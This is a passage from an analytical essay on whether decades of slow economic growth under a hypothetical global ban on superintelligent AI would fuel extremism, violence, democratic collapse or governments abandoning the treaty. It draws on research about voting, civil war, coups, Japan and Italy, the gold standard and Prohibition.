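This study also conflicts with the zero-sum research. In Friedman's account, growth makes people more generous, so they support helping the poor. Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum people, who tend to have seen less growth, want more redistribution, and they measured this partly with the same question about government provision. Perhaps people support redistribution out of generosity in good times and grievance in bad ones. The two effects would then partly cancel out, which might be why Davis and Knauss found that the growth rate itself made no difference. Either way, strong support for the welfare state in a poll would be poor evidence of whether citizens were getting along.

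### Votes for the far right

Votes are better evidence than opinions because they decide who governs. *Growth and Extremism* (Brueckner and Gruener, 2016) provides the most direct test, using surveys of voting intentions that the European Commission ran twice a year in 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002. When growth in income per person was one percentage point lower, support for extreme right-wing parties was up to one percentage point higher. Support for the extreme left did not change consistently.

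Extremism could itself slow growth, for instance by scaring off investors. To deal with this, Brueckner and Gruener used changes in the world price of oil. A jump in the price hurts a country that imports a lot of oil more than one that imports little, whatever is happening in that country's politics. They found that the part of growth that came from oil prices still affected extremism.

Friedman's explanation would be that people react to changes in their living standards. Another common explanation is that voters punish governments for poor results. Brueckner and Gruener point out that neither explains why disappointed voters would turn to extremists rather than support the moderate opposition.

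They offer a third explanation based on risk. In their model, an extreme party takes away the incomes of some people and shares the money among everyone else. A voter who is spared today gains at once but might be among the victims later. If the economy is growing fast, the voter's future income is large, and so is the potential loss. If incomes are flat, the voter has less to lose, so supporting the party is more attractive.

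Suppose the present and the future are 25 years apart, and in each period the party takes everything earned by a randomly chosen tenth of the population. It also collects a 10% income tax and divides the proceeds among those it has spared. If voters are moderately risk-averse and don't discount the future, the formula implies that the party appeals to spared voters who earn less than 95% of the average income when growth is 2%, and less than 101% when growth is 0.2%. These inputs are invented, and the change in the party's support is modest unless many voters earn close to the average.

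The model also predicts that growth should not affect support for a party whose targets are predictable. Brueckner and Gruener think this is why the far left did not benefit from slow growth. Communists always meant to take from the rich, whereas the Nazis kept adding to the groups they persecuted. The explanation is ingenious, but it would be surprising if many of the people who turned to the French National Front in the 1980s had compared their odds of becoming victims in this way. In a VoxEU column, the two economists concluded more simply that their results support Friedman.

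By this estimate, a permanent fall in growth from 2% to 0.2% would shift the vote by no more than about two points. That could tip a close election or bring a small party into parliament, but on its own it would not put an extremist government in power. The estimate is based on ups and downs around each country's own average, measured every six months, so it is evidence about short slowdowns. A country where growth was always low would have no better years to compare with.

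Other European studies have similar findings and the same limitation. Rao, Raschky and Tombazos (2018) found that small fluctuations in income per person significantly affected far-right votes, which rose when incomes fell. They concluded that a steadily recovering world economy might push some far-right parties back out of parliament. The far right has instead gained ground in much of Europe since then, though a pandemic and a burst of inflation interrupted the recovery. EconPol's *Economic Causes for the Rise of Populism* finds that a rise of one percentage point in the share of German households below the poverty line is associated with a rise of half a point in the vote share of extreme right-wing parties in federal elections. A government could prevent a rise in poverty with welfare payments even if the economy never grew, provided it was willing to levy the taxes to fund them.

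### Long depressions and financial crises

A few months of slow growth may have quite different effects from a depression lasting years. The economic historians Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke studied 171 elections in 28 countries between the two world wars to see how many votes went to right-wing parties that wanted to replace the political system. A single year of contraction made little difference to how well those parties did, but their support grew where the economy had done badly for several years in a row.

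Of the findings on voting, this one most helps the argument against a ban, because it suggests that disappointment accumulates. But the interwar depression was a long slump, and a country growing at 0.2% a year has no such fall in income. The interwar data can't show whether a decade of such slow growth would feel like a long depression or like nothing much.

The effect also depended on the country. It was strongest where democracy was new, where an extremist party already existed, and where the voting system let small parties into parliament easily. Britain and the United States also had a terrible decade, but extremists failed there. Several of the countries most able to build superintelligence are old democracies. China, whose compliance would matter as much as any country's, does not hold competitive national elections, so voting studies can't show how its government would respond to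 stagnation.

Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied a much longer period, covering more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% of the vote would end up with about 13%. Neither ordinary recessions nor severe economic shocks that began outside the financial system had this effect. Most of the political damage faded within about ten years.

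Their results suggest that lost income is not the only thing that drives people to extremes. If it were, a deep recession should be about as dangerous as a banking crisis of the same depth. Financial crises also make people angry because bankers keep their bonuses, taxpayers fund bailouts, and debtors and creditors spend years in disputes. Stagnation under a ban would have none of these features unless it made financial crises more common. The simulations by Terry-Doyle and Barrett did produce more frequent and deeper crises at zero growth, but those crises were falls in output of any kind, not specifically financial crises.

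### Whether people would get used to it

Everyone in these studies either remembered growth or lived in a world where other countries were growing. By the fifth generation of a global ban, neither would be true. The evidence on how people would adapt is mixed, mostly because it concerns different feelings.

Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* links support for populists in Europe to "nostalgic deprivation", the belief that people like oneself have lost wealth, respect or influence over the past generation. This anger should die out after a few generations without growth, because people would no longer have a better past to look back on. But they could still feel that their group had lost respect or influence, since those can shift between groups whether or not the economy grows.

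The Davis and Knauss results imply that people adjust to a new growth rate within about five years. Davis and Knauss connect this to the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that richer people in a country are happier than poorer ones, but that average happiness does not rise as the whole country gets richer. He argued that this happens because people judge their lives by a standard that rises with everyone's income. That standard could presumably stop rising when incomes do. Other economists dispute the paradox and say that people in richer countries are happier.

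Attitudes that parents pass on to their children change much more slowly. Chinoy and colleagues found that Americans who grew up in counties that relied more on enslaved labour in 1860 still see the world in more zero-sum terms, even after accounting for their race and whether they had enslaved ancestors. People whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants during the mass immigration of 1860 to 1920 see it in less zero-sum terms today, though having grown up in such a county themselves no longer makes a difference.

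If growth works like this, the generation that grew up just after a ban might keep much of its parents' optimism. Zero-sum thinking would build up over three or four generations and take as long to fade if growth returned. This could give some comfort to supporters of a twenty- or thirty-year pause, which would end before most of the change arrived, but not to supporters of an indefinite ban.

In Brueckner and Gruener's risk model, voters do not adapt to slow growth. They care about how much they stand to lose in future, and someone whose family has had flat incomes for two hundred years has as little to lose as someone whose income stopped growing last year. If the model is right about why slow growth helps the far right, the extra votes would be permanent. The increase would also be limited, because nothing in the model makes resentment grow from one generation to the next.

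Adaptation might also leave people calm but not content. *Zerosum Thinking*, by Carvalho, Bergeron and colleagues, examines beliefs that discourage effort, including fear of envy, faith in luck, and disdain for people who compete. In their model, such beliefs spread when one person's gain really is another's loss. The beliefs help at first by preventing wasteful competition, but they slow growth in the long run, so a society that adapted to stagnation this way would find it harder to escape. Data from the Democratic Republic of Congo and the World Values Survey fit the model's predictions. People with moderately discouraging beliefs were better off materially than people with none, but the stronger people's beliefs were, the less satisfied they were with their lives.

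## Whether slow growth leads to violence and the fall of governments

People who resent immigrants or vote for extremists seldom start civil wars. The argument against an AI ban holds only if slow growth destabilizes some government so badly that it turns to forbidden AI despite the risk. There is good evidence that poverty leads to coups and civil wars, and some evidence that sudden falls in income do too, but much less evidence that slow growth destabilizes countries that are already rich.

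### Rain and civil war in Africa

War damages economies, and investors may pull out before the fighting starts, so a correlation between slow growth and war can't show which caused the other. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) addresses this problem by using changes in rainfall to estimate how economic shocks affect conflict. Farmers in a typical sub-Saharan country irrigate only about 1% of their land, so a dry year reduces national income, and war doesn't affect how much rain falls.

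"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" studied 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. A 20% fall in rainfall, about a typical yearly change, lowered growth by roughly one percentage point that year and half a point the next. The paper then used only the part of growth that rainfall explained to predict civil conflict, meaning fighting between a government and an armed group that killed at least 25 people in a year. The countries were in conflict in 27% of the years. A five-point drop in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by about 12 percentage points, nearly half the average rate. But by the same estimates, a country would have to lose practically all its rain to lose five points of growth in one year, so the 12-point figure extrapolates far beyond typical changes in rainfall.

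Miguel and colleagues blame the violence on weak states and idle young men. When farm incomes fall, joining a militia pays relatively better, and a government with poor roads and a weak army can't stop the recruiting. Richer and more democratic African countries were no safer than the rest.

Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected that the researchers had measured yearly changes in rainfall, which can mislead. If a country that normally gets 1,000 mm of rain has one very wet year with 1,250 mm and then goes back to 1,000, rainfall has dropped by 20% without a drought. When Ciccone used the amount of rain instead of the change, he found that conflict tended to come two years after unusually wet years, and that dry years did not make it more likely.

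He also showed how the error could arise. Suppose rain always raises the risk of conflict, with a weight of 1 for this year's rain, 1 for last year's and 2 for the year before that. By his formula, a researcher who looked only at yearly changes would get an effect of (1 + 1 − 2 × 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.67, for last year's change, and conclude that rain prevents conflict. In data running to 2009, Ciccone found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

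Miguel and Satyanath (2011) replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* that Ciccone had tested only whether the weather affects conflict, not whether the economy does. When they used his preferred measure of rainfall to predict growth, a five-point drop in growth still raised the chance of conflict by about 9.5 points, though the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Rainfall stopped predicting African growth after 1999, perhaps because industries other than farming had grown, so they thought the later data could not settle the question. They also argued for studying changes rather than levels, because people react strongly to recent losses.

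An earlier and longer reply, *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, accused Ciccone of using incorrect code and outdated data, and he answered with another note, *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict* (2011). Miguel and Satyanath concede that results in this field can change with a new version of the data. They put more trust in local studies, which link bad economic shocks to land invasions in Brazil, rebel recruitment in Burundi and riots in India. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that a sudden loss of income can set off violence in a poor farming country, but nobody knows how much it raises the risk.

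None of this evidence comes close to a test of stagnation. African incomes shrank by about 0.5% a year on average in the original sample, so the region was stagnant as well as poor, but the method compares good and bad years within each country and does not measure the effect of the long-run trend. Miguel and colleagues also found that rainfall was not reliably related to growth in industrialised countries, the countries that could build superintelligence.

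### Low incomes and low growth

In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the wealthiest, and less likely when the economy was growing. One coup also made another more likely, which is the "coup trap" of the title. They found little sign that coups slowed later growth, so causation seems to run mostly from poverty to coups.

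Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, found much the same for democracies. They followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and counted 39 democracies that turned into dictatorships. None fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055 in 1985 dollars, or about $18,000 at today's prices. Democracies above that income lasted a combined 736 years. The table below regroups their figures.

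| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Democracies that failed after income fell | Democracies that failed after income rose |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 5 in 23 years (22% a year) | 4 in 49 years (8%) |
| $1,001–2,000 | 7 in 84 years (8%) | 7 in 161 years (4%) |
| $2,001–4,000 | 5 in 82 years (6%) | 7 in 252 years (3%) |
| $4,001–7,000 | 2 in 67 years (3%) | 2 in 274 years (0.7%) |
| Above $7,000 | None in 107 years | None in 512 years |

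Falling incomes endangered democracies at almost every income level except the highest. Among growing democracies, the pace of growth mattered little. Those growing by less than 5% a year failed at a rate of 1.7% a year, against 1.3% for those growing faster. Przeworski and Limongi also looked for effects of growth over longer periods and found none. The risk came from a single bad year, and a long run of poor years before it did not add to that risk. This is a problem for the argument against a ban, which depends on disappointment building up over decades.

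They argue that rich democracies are safe because the wealth people already have deters them from fighting for power. Rival groups can share income under democratic rules, or fight for a dictatorship that gives the winner everything. Extra money is worth less to people who are already comfortable, so they gain less from winning in a rich country. A rich country also takes longer to rebuild what the fighting destroys.

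Friedman claims the opposite, that rising incomes keep a society decent and a high income alone does not. Both claims can be right if growth affects how people treat each other while wealth decides whether the state survives. A rich country that stopped growing might then become nastier without collapsing. A country with an income of $50,000 that grew at 0.2% a year for two centuries would reach about $75,000, several times the level at which democracies stopped failing.

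Poor countries would fare much worse. At 2% growth, a country with an income of $2,000 reaches the Argentine threshold in 56 years, and at 0.2% it takes more than 550. A poor country could grow faster by adopting technology that rich countries already have, but one that couldn't do so would spend centuries in the income range where coups and democratic failures are common. Stagnation would do these countries serious harm, even though few of them have the compute to endanger a ban.

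Slow growth would also bring more years of falling income. If growth varies by about 2.5 points around its average, income falls in roughly one year in five when the average is 2%, and in nearly half when it is 0.2%. At Przeworski and Limongi's average failure rates, this drop in growth would raise a democracy's chance of failing from about 2.4% a year to 3.3%. Most of the failures they recorded were in poor countries, so the calculation is weak evidence about rich ones.

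The clean record of rich democracies offers supporters of the ban only limited reassurance. If the true risk of failure were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in 736 combined years. At that rate, about a third of rich democracies would fail within a century. Przeworski and Limongi say that rich democracies went through 252 years of economic crisis without a failure, but their own table has only about 135 such years, so the evidence from crises is even thinner.

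Economists also dispute whether wealth itself protects democracies. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, by Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, argues that historical differences made some countries both rich and democratic. Once the paper allows for fixed differences between countries, the link between income and democracy disappears. *Democracy, Development and the International System*, by the political scientist Carles Boix, argues that development does stabilise democracies. The dispute matters less here, because a country that stopped growing would keep both its history and its wealth. Either explanation therefore leaves it better protected than Argentina was.

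### Rulers who dismantle democracy from within

Elected leaders now undermine democracies more often than soldiers overthrow them. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, sorted past democratic failures by type. In data from Polity, which rates political systems back to the early 1800s, sitting leaders caused 49% of failures and coups 44%. In data from the campaign group Freedom House, which start in 1972, leaders caused 76%. Coups have become much rarer, and Treisman doesn't think leaders subvert democracy unusually often by historical standards.

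He still finds that democracies with high incomes and long experience of democracy are more likely to survive. Good Authority, a political science website, published risk estimates from this work. The estimated annual chance of a democratic breakdown in the United States was below one in 3,000 by 2016. The risk was 78 times higher in Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher in Chile the year before its 1973 coup. At one in 3,000 a year, American democracy would have a 94% chance of lasting two centuries. The estimate takes growth into account, but it can't be used to predict the effects of centuries of stagnation, because no country in the data has been through them.

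Events since 2016 make that number look too reassuring. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, American democracy has fallen back to its 1965 level under President Trump. The American economy grew in most of those years, and faster than the economies of many rich countries whose institutions held up better. Still, *Why Democracies Survive* finds that in the century to 2019, democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down.

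Inequality may be a better explanation than slow growth. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, examined 23 periods between 1995 and 2020 when elected leaders weakened the courts, the press or elections. In a model based on inequality alone, a country as equal as Sweden had a 4% chance of being in such a period in a given year. The chance was 8.4% for a country as unequal as the United States and 31% for one as unequal as South Africa. Income per person made no clear difference until they allowed for the general rise in such periods over time. Unequal democracies were at risk even if they were old. A ban might limit inequality by holding back AI, but it could also widen it if Piketty is right that slow growth favours the owners of capital.

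Legitimacy is harder to measure than coups, and the evidence that losing it brings down governments is mixed. The political scientist Christopher Claassen combined answers to 52 survey questions about democracy from 1988 to 2017. He estimated that a large, lasting fall in public support for democracy eventually lowers a country's liberal democracy score by 8 to 12 points out of 100. Treisman doubts that such findings explain recent backsliding in established liberal democracies. Democracies may also gain public support as they survive, which would make the effect of support look larger than it is.

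Dictatorships matter as much as democracies here, because China is one. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, dictatorships ended at a rate of 2.6% a year after income fell and 1.8% after it rose, a smaller gap than among democracies. Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, likewise found that faster growth makes a ruler more likely to stay in power in the short run.

The Soviet Union is the most worrying example. Its growth had been fading for well over a decade when the state broke up in 1991, and it had a superpower's army. Friedman thinks one trigger was that enough people, including almost the whole party elite, saw that they were falling further behind the West. In 1990 the average Soviet living standard was a third of the American one. If every country kept to a worldwide AI ban, there would be no booming rival to envy. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and nationalism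 in the Soviet republics also contributed greatly to the collapse, so slow growth does not fully explain it.

### Japan and Italy

Two rich democracies have already lived with weak growth for a generation. Japan's property and share bubbles burst in the early 1990s, and its income per person then grew by about 0.8% a year until 2019. Much of that weakness came from ageing, and output per person of working age did not stagnate. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) divides output by the number of people aged 15 to 64. On that measure Japan grew by 31.9% between 1998 and 2019, or about 1.3% a year, slightly more than the United States at 29.5%.

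Japanese voters became apathetic more than angry. Turnout in elections to the lower house fell from 73% in 1990 to 53% in 2014, and was 54% in 2024. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed since 1955, was out of office for only about four years between 1990 and 2025. Japanese voters have long told pollsters that they distrust their politicians, but the political scientist Susan Pharr traced this to corruption scandals more than to the economy. Recorded crime fell by about 80% in the two decades after 2002. In 2025 Sanseito, a party with the slogan "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the upper house. That looks more like what Friedman predicted, but it happened 35 years after the slowdown began.

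The Japanese government maintained some of this calm by borrowing. Public debt rose from below 70% of yearly output in 1990 to well above 200% now. A country could not keep adding debt at that rate for three hundred years.

Italy is a closer match for a world under a ban. Its income per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. Because the share of Italians aged 15 to 64 fell from about 67% to 64%, output per working-age adult rose by about 5%. That is 0.3% a year, almost exactly the growth rate at issue in the argument.

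Italians did lose faith in their politicians. In 2013 only about one in ten told the European Commission's pollsters that they trusted the government or parliament. Turnout in general elections fell from 81% in 2001 to 64% in 2022. Voters also switched parties quickly. The Five Star Movement, founded in 2009, won almost a third of the vote in 2018 and about 15% four years later. Brothers of Italy, whose roots go back to the post-fascist right, rose from 4% to 26% in the same four years and took over the government. The old ruling parties had collapsed earlier, in a bribery scandal between 1992 and 1994, so the stagnation can't have caused their collapse.

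Even so, Italian governments still changed hands by the ordinary rules. Homicides fell from more than 1,900 in 1991 to roughly 300 a year. Italy saw far more political violence in the 1970s, when the economy was growing by around 3% a year and the Red Brigades, a far-left terrorist group, kidnapped and murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro. Stagnation seems to have driven voters away from Italian parties without weakening the state's authority.

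Italy and Japan had slow growth while other economies grew faster, so Italians could move to Germany for work and Japanese firms could sell to a booming China. Two decades is also short enough for most voters to remember better times and hope for their return. Italy shows that a rich democracy can get through one generation of near-zero growth, but a century of it could turn out very differently.

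### Tokugawa Japan and royal France

Longer cases exist only among poor farming societies. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. Economic historians estimate growth in that time at roughly 0.1% a year, and the population hardly changed from the 1720s to the 1840s. After the siege of Osaka in 1615 and a mostly Christian revolt at Shimabara in 1637–38, Japan had no major war for more than two hundred years.

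The shoguns kept this peace by making rebellion almost impossible. Regional lords had to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave their families there as hostages when they went home. The journeys and the second household used up money that could have paid for an army. The government banned Christianity, made leaving the country punishable by death, and organised commoners into groups of about five households that were responsible for each other's crimes. Peasants still protested, in around 3,000 recorded incidents, mostly local and mostly about taxes. Famines in the 1730s, 1780s and 1830s killed hundreds of thousands of people. In 1837 a former police official in Osaka, Oshio Heihachiro, led an armed rising over the price of rice, which the authorities put down within a day.

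A society can keep the peace for over two centuries without growth, as Tokugawa Japan did. But it relied on the sort of controls that Barnett fears a ban would need, and its people had never known growth, so they could not miss it. The shoguns also restricted technology, including the building of large ocean-going ships. The system fell after warships arrived in 1853 from the United States, which had never agreed to its restrictions. A worldwide AI ban would have no such outsiders, but a single state leaving would create one.

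France grew about as little in the same period, with no lasting rise in income per person between the late Middle Ages and the early nineteenth century. But it was at war for about half the years between 1635 and 1783. It also had a civil war, the Fronde, from 1648 to 1653, and famines as bad as Japan's. The monarchy went bankrupt, largely from paying for its wars, and fell in the Revolution.

The contrast between Japan and France has little to do with growth rates. Japan had one ruler who could disarm everybody else, while France had powerful neighbours and a king, Louis XIV, who wanted their territory. A world under a ban would be more like Europe than Japan, because it would consist of rival states. But those states would have nuclear weapons and at least one treaty in common, the ban itself.

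### Turchin's theory of crisis

The structural-demographic theory of Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history, is the fullest account of why long spells of hardship end in upheaval. Set out in *Ages of Discord* (2016) and *End Times* (2023), it builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on early modern revolutions. In the theory, farming societies go through a cycle that takes two or three centuries. The population grows until land is scarce, wages fall, and landowners get rich from high rents. The rich multiply until there are far more of them than positions of power, and those left out recruit angry commoners to their side. Meanwhile the state spends more than it collects and can no longer pay its soldiers.

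Turchin turns this into an index:

political stress = mass mobilisation × elite competition × state distress

Mass mobilisation rises when wages fall relative to output per person and when many people are young and live in cities. Elite competition rises with the number of rich or highly educated people chasing each top job. State distress combines public debt with distrust of the government. Stress is the product of these three, so a moderate rise in all of them is dangerous. If each goes up by half, stress is about 3.4 times as high.

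This part of the index measures wages relative to output per person, so a ban that left both flat would not change it. In the United States it rose after about 1980, while the economy was growing, because ordinary wages lagged behind output. An AI boom that doubled output and left wages flat would raise the index much more than stagnation would. The stagnation that Jones describes also comes with shrinking populations. That would make workers scarce and might raise their wages, as happened in England after the Black Death. It would also mean fewer of the young people who join street protests.

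The other two parts of the index are less favorable to a ban. A shrinking population leaves fewer taxpayers to support more pensioners, so debts would probably grow. If universities kept producing ambitious graduates while the number of good jobs stayed fixed, competition for those jobs would increase.

In 2010 Turchin forecast that instability in the United States and western Europe would rise towards a peak around 2020. The riots of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 brought him many readers. But one correct forecast is weak support for a theory of cycles that last centuries, and Turchin didn't predict what would happen or to whom.

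His data have drawn the most criticism. He measures the hardship of past centuries partly through stand-ins such as people's height and age at marriage. His count of American political violence since 1780 depends on what newspapers chose to report. Few societies have left records of more than two or three full cycles, which makes it easy to choose dates that fit. A 2019 paper in *Nature* on religion and the growth of states used Seshat, the historical database he co-founded. Critics showed that its conclusion depended on treating missing records as evidence of absence. The researchers retracted it in 2021 and later published a new analysis that they said supported the same conclusion. The paper was not about political stress, but gaps in the record are just as large a problem in research on that subject.

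### War between states

Most of the research above leaves out wars between countries, and Miguel and colleagues explicitly set them aside. But a war between great powers would probably end a ban faster than any coup, and invasion has destroyed democracies that were in no trouble at home. Treisman lists fourteen cases in which an invasion ended a democracy, most of them in western Europe and five in 1940, including France. Friedman blames France's collaborationist Vichy regime on a long economic stagnation before the war. Stagnation may explain why so many French politicians were willing to collaborate, but the regime came to power only after Germany defeated France.

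The evidence on whether slow growth leads to war is mixed. The political scientist Joshua Goldstein, in *Long Cycles* (1988), studied wars between great powers from 1495 to 1975 and found that they were much bloodier during long economic upswings than during downswings. His explanation is that states fight big wars when they can afford them. If he is right, stagnation would make great-power wars smaller, though not necessarily rarer.

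*Winter is Coming* (2017), by the economists Murat Iyigun, Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, suggests that long hardship can lead to violence. They matched temperatures to conflicts in Europe, North Africa and the Near East from 1400 to 1900. Cooling, which ruined harvests, was associated with more conflict, and the effect was larger where the previous fifty years had also been cooling. Of the evidence on violence, this comes closest to supporting the claim that hardship builds up over generations. But colder weather made people in farming societies hungry, whereas a rich country growing at 0.2% would have as much to eat as before.

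Since 1945 the great powers have avoided fighting each other directly on any large scale, apart from the Korean War. The same decades brought the fastest growth in history, along with nuclear weapons, American alliances and the United Nations. With only one such period to study, nobody can say how much of the peace came from growth.

Differences in growth between rivals may matter more than the average. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that powerful states are most likely to start a major war when they expect a steep decline and think they still have the upper hand. A ban that held every country to the same slow growth per person would remove one common cause of shifts in relative power, but population change would still cause others. The United Nations' 2024 projections have China shrinking from about 1.4 billion people to 630 million by 2100,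 while the United States grows from about 345 million to 420 million. If income per person rose equally fast in both countries, China's economy would lose more than 60% of its size relative to America's. Advanced AI could replace the missing workers, so a government facing that decline would have a reason to want it even without unrest at home.

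## Whether governments drop costly commitments in hard times

A government can lose its voters' trust or face riots and still keep its treaties. No AI ban has existed, so any evidence that strain at home leads governments to break such a commitment has to come from other promises they made in good times and found hard to keep in bad ones. The gold standard is the most useful case because dozens of countries made the same promise, went through the same slump and abandoned the promise one after another.

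### The price of staying on gold

A country on the gold standard exchanged its money for gold at a fixed price and let gold cross its borders freely. Exchange rates between such countries could not move, and each country's money supply depended on how much gold its central bank held. If the law required gold worth 40% of the notes in circulation, a central bank holding only that minimum would have to withdraw 2.5 million in notes after losing 1 million in gold.

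In 1928 the United States raised interest rates, and American loans stopped reaching the countries that relied on them. Wolf's *Scylla and Charybdis* (2008) describes how these countries had to raise their own interest rates to keep capital from leaving. This pushed prices down, but wages and debts did not fall with them. After prices fell 20%, a farmer who had owed the price of 1,000 sacks of wheat owed the price of 1,250. Firms dismissed workers, borrowers went bankrupt, and the banks that had lent to them came under pressure.

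The promise was therefore causing much of the hardship, and people could see that. According to VoxEU, international commitments became "a focus for domestic political disorder" once they required falling prices. The growth lost to an AI ban would be much harder to see.

The dates below mostly follow *The Ends of 30 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2020), which found that historians disagree about when several countries left the gold standard.

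| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1929 | Argentina stops exchanging pesos for gold |
| January 1931 | Australia devalues sharply |
| July 1931 | Germany and Hungary restrict foreign exchange but keep their official gold prices |
| September 1931 | Britain leaves, and Sweden and Denmark follow |
| December 1931 | Japan leaves |
| April 1933 | The United States devalues the dollar |
| 1934 | Italy restricts foreign exchange |
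| March 1935 | Belgium devalues |
| April 1936 | Poland restricts foreign exchange |
| September 1936 | France, the Netherlands and Switzerland give up |

Among exits from the gold standard, Britain's is the most relevant to stagnation. Britain had returned to gold in 1925 at the pre-war rate, which made its exports expensive, and more than a million people were out of work for most of the next six years. British governments stayed on gold anyway. They left only in 1931, about two months after investors began a run on the country's reserves. Slow growth under an AI ban would be more like those six years than the 1931 crisis, unless it also made financial crises more common.

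Germany stayed on the gold standard in name but left it in practice. It never changed its official gold price, but from July 1931 Germans could no longer move money abroad freely, so the price meant less and less. Before 1933 many Germans saw this gold parity as a defence against Hitler, but his government kept it on paper while rearming. A state could similarly remain a party to an AI ban treaty while reinterpreting what it forbids.

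### Why the others followed

Leaving the gold standard helped economies recover quickly. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries between 1929 and 1935. For every ten percentage points that a country had cut from its currency's gold value, its industrial production in 1935 was about seven points higher relative to 1929. By their estimate, production in 1935 would be 15% below its 1929 level in a country that had kept the full gold value, and 13% above it in one that had cut the value to 59%, as Britain had.

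Eichengreen and Sachs find that, in their annual data, every devaluation came before the recovery began, which counts against the possibility that countries left the gold standard more easily because they were already recovering. They also point out that a country's readiness to leave depended largely on its experience in the 1920s. The French had lived through repeated currency crises between 1922 and 1926 and would not consider devaluation for a decade, whereas the British had no such experience and, once off gold, hardly discussed returning to it.

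Ten countries is a small sample, but Ellison and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger one. They used more than 230,000 observations to estimate what people in 30 countries expected prices to do each month. Where the date of exit was clear, people generally began to expect higher prices afterwards, and the real cost of borrowing fell. For five countries, including Sweden and Australia, they also estimated what would have happened without an exit, and concluded that leaving probably caused the change.

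Each country that left the gold standard made it harder for the others to stay. A country that devalued sold its exports more cheaply and gained gold, while its trading partners lost sales and often gold too. Investors then looked for the next currency likely to fall, and they and some central banks protected themselves by swapping foreign money for gold. This reduced the amount of money that the remaining gold could support. Eichengreen and Sachs call the devaluations "sporadic and uncoordinated", and argue that everyone would probably have gained if all countries had devalued together and expanded their money supplies. A general exit from an AI ban would be different, since supporters of a ban think it could kill everyone.

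Wolf studied monthly data on eight European countries from 1928 to 1936 to find what predicted leaving the gold standard. Falling prices, bank withdrawals, low gold reserves, democracy and an independent central bank all made leaving more likely. Countries also tended to leave when their main trading partner had left. Unemployment and industrial output did not help predict exits once he accounted for prices. Among countries that owed money abroad, the chance of leaving rose with each month spent on gold. The argument against an AI ban relies on this kind of accumulating strain.

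One version of the model matched the exact month of exit for seven of the eight countries, but this is not strong evidence for the model because it has more coefficients than there were exits to explain. But the findings about prices, banks and trading partners fit what historians have said about individual countries.

Poland was a debtor under severe strain, but it stayed on gold for more than four years after its neighbour Czechoslovakia had left. Wolf's model suggests that Poland would have left in July 1934 if it had been as democratic as Czechoslovakia, in December 1932 if its trade ties to France had been as weak as Czechoslovakia's, and in March 1932 if both had been true. He thinks the ties to France mattered because the Polish government feared a German attack and wanted French loans, including for weapons. In a separate article, Wolf (2007) finds strong evidence for this explanation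 until about mid-1933, after which Poland began to rethink its strategy.

Poland's experience is the best evidence from the gold standard that a state will endure a deep slump to keep a commitment it thinks its survival depends on. But the Polish government left gold once its view of the danger had changed.

France did not devalue until 1936, even though its industrial recovery had stalled in 1933. In May 1936 voters elected the Popular Front, a left-wing alliance that rejected further cuts in prices and wages. The new government still spent months trying to arrange a joint devaluation with Britain and the United States. In September it announced a rearmament programme of 21 billion francs, partly because Germany had lengthened its military service. Large sums of money left the country, and France devalued on 25 September. Germany's military expansion did more than the slump to trigger the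 devaluation.

### Beer and the budget

Americans had written Prohibition, the ban on making and selling alcoholic drinks, into their constitution, which made it hard to repeal. Repeal needed the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped to write the Eighteenth Amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by 5 December.

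The United States repealed Prohibition in large part because it needed tax revenue. Alcohol had supplied about a third of federal revenue just before the First World War, and Congress could afford to give that up only because the new income tax had replaced it. But income tax receipts fell by about two-thirds between 1930 and 1933. In *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), Donald Boudreaux and A. C. Pritchard argue that the government's need for money explains both the adoption of Prohibition and its repeal. Wealthy campaigners for repeal also hoped that a tax on alcohol would let Congress cut their income taxes. By 1936 alcohol again brought in more than a tenth of federal revenue.

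Supporters of repeal also promised jobs in breweries, and pointed to gang violence and widespread contempt for the law. Opposition had been growing before the slump, and New York had repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. But in 1928 Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, easily beat an opponent who did not, and in 1929 Congress raised the maximum sentence for a first offence to five years. The Depression turned a policy that was unpopular in some cities into one that hardly any politician would defend. In Finland, which had also banned alcohol, about 70% voted to end the ban in a referendum at the end of 1931, and lost revenue was again among the reasons.

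In April 1933, while the constitution still banned intoxicating liquor, Congress legalised beer with up to 3.2% alcohol by declaring that it was not intoxicating. Governments could similarly weaken an AI ban that depends on a definition of superintelligence by narrowing that definition.

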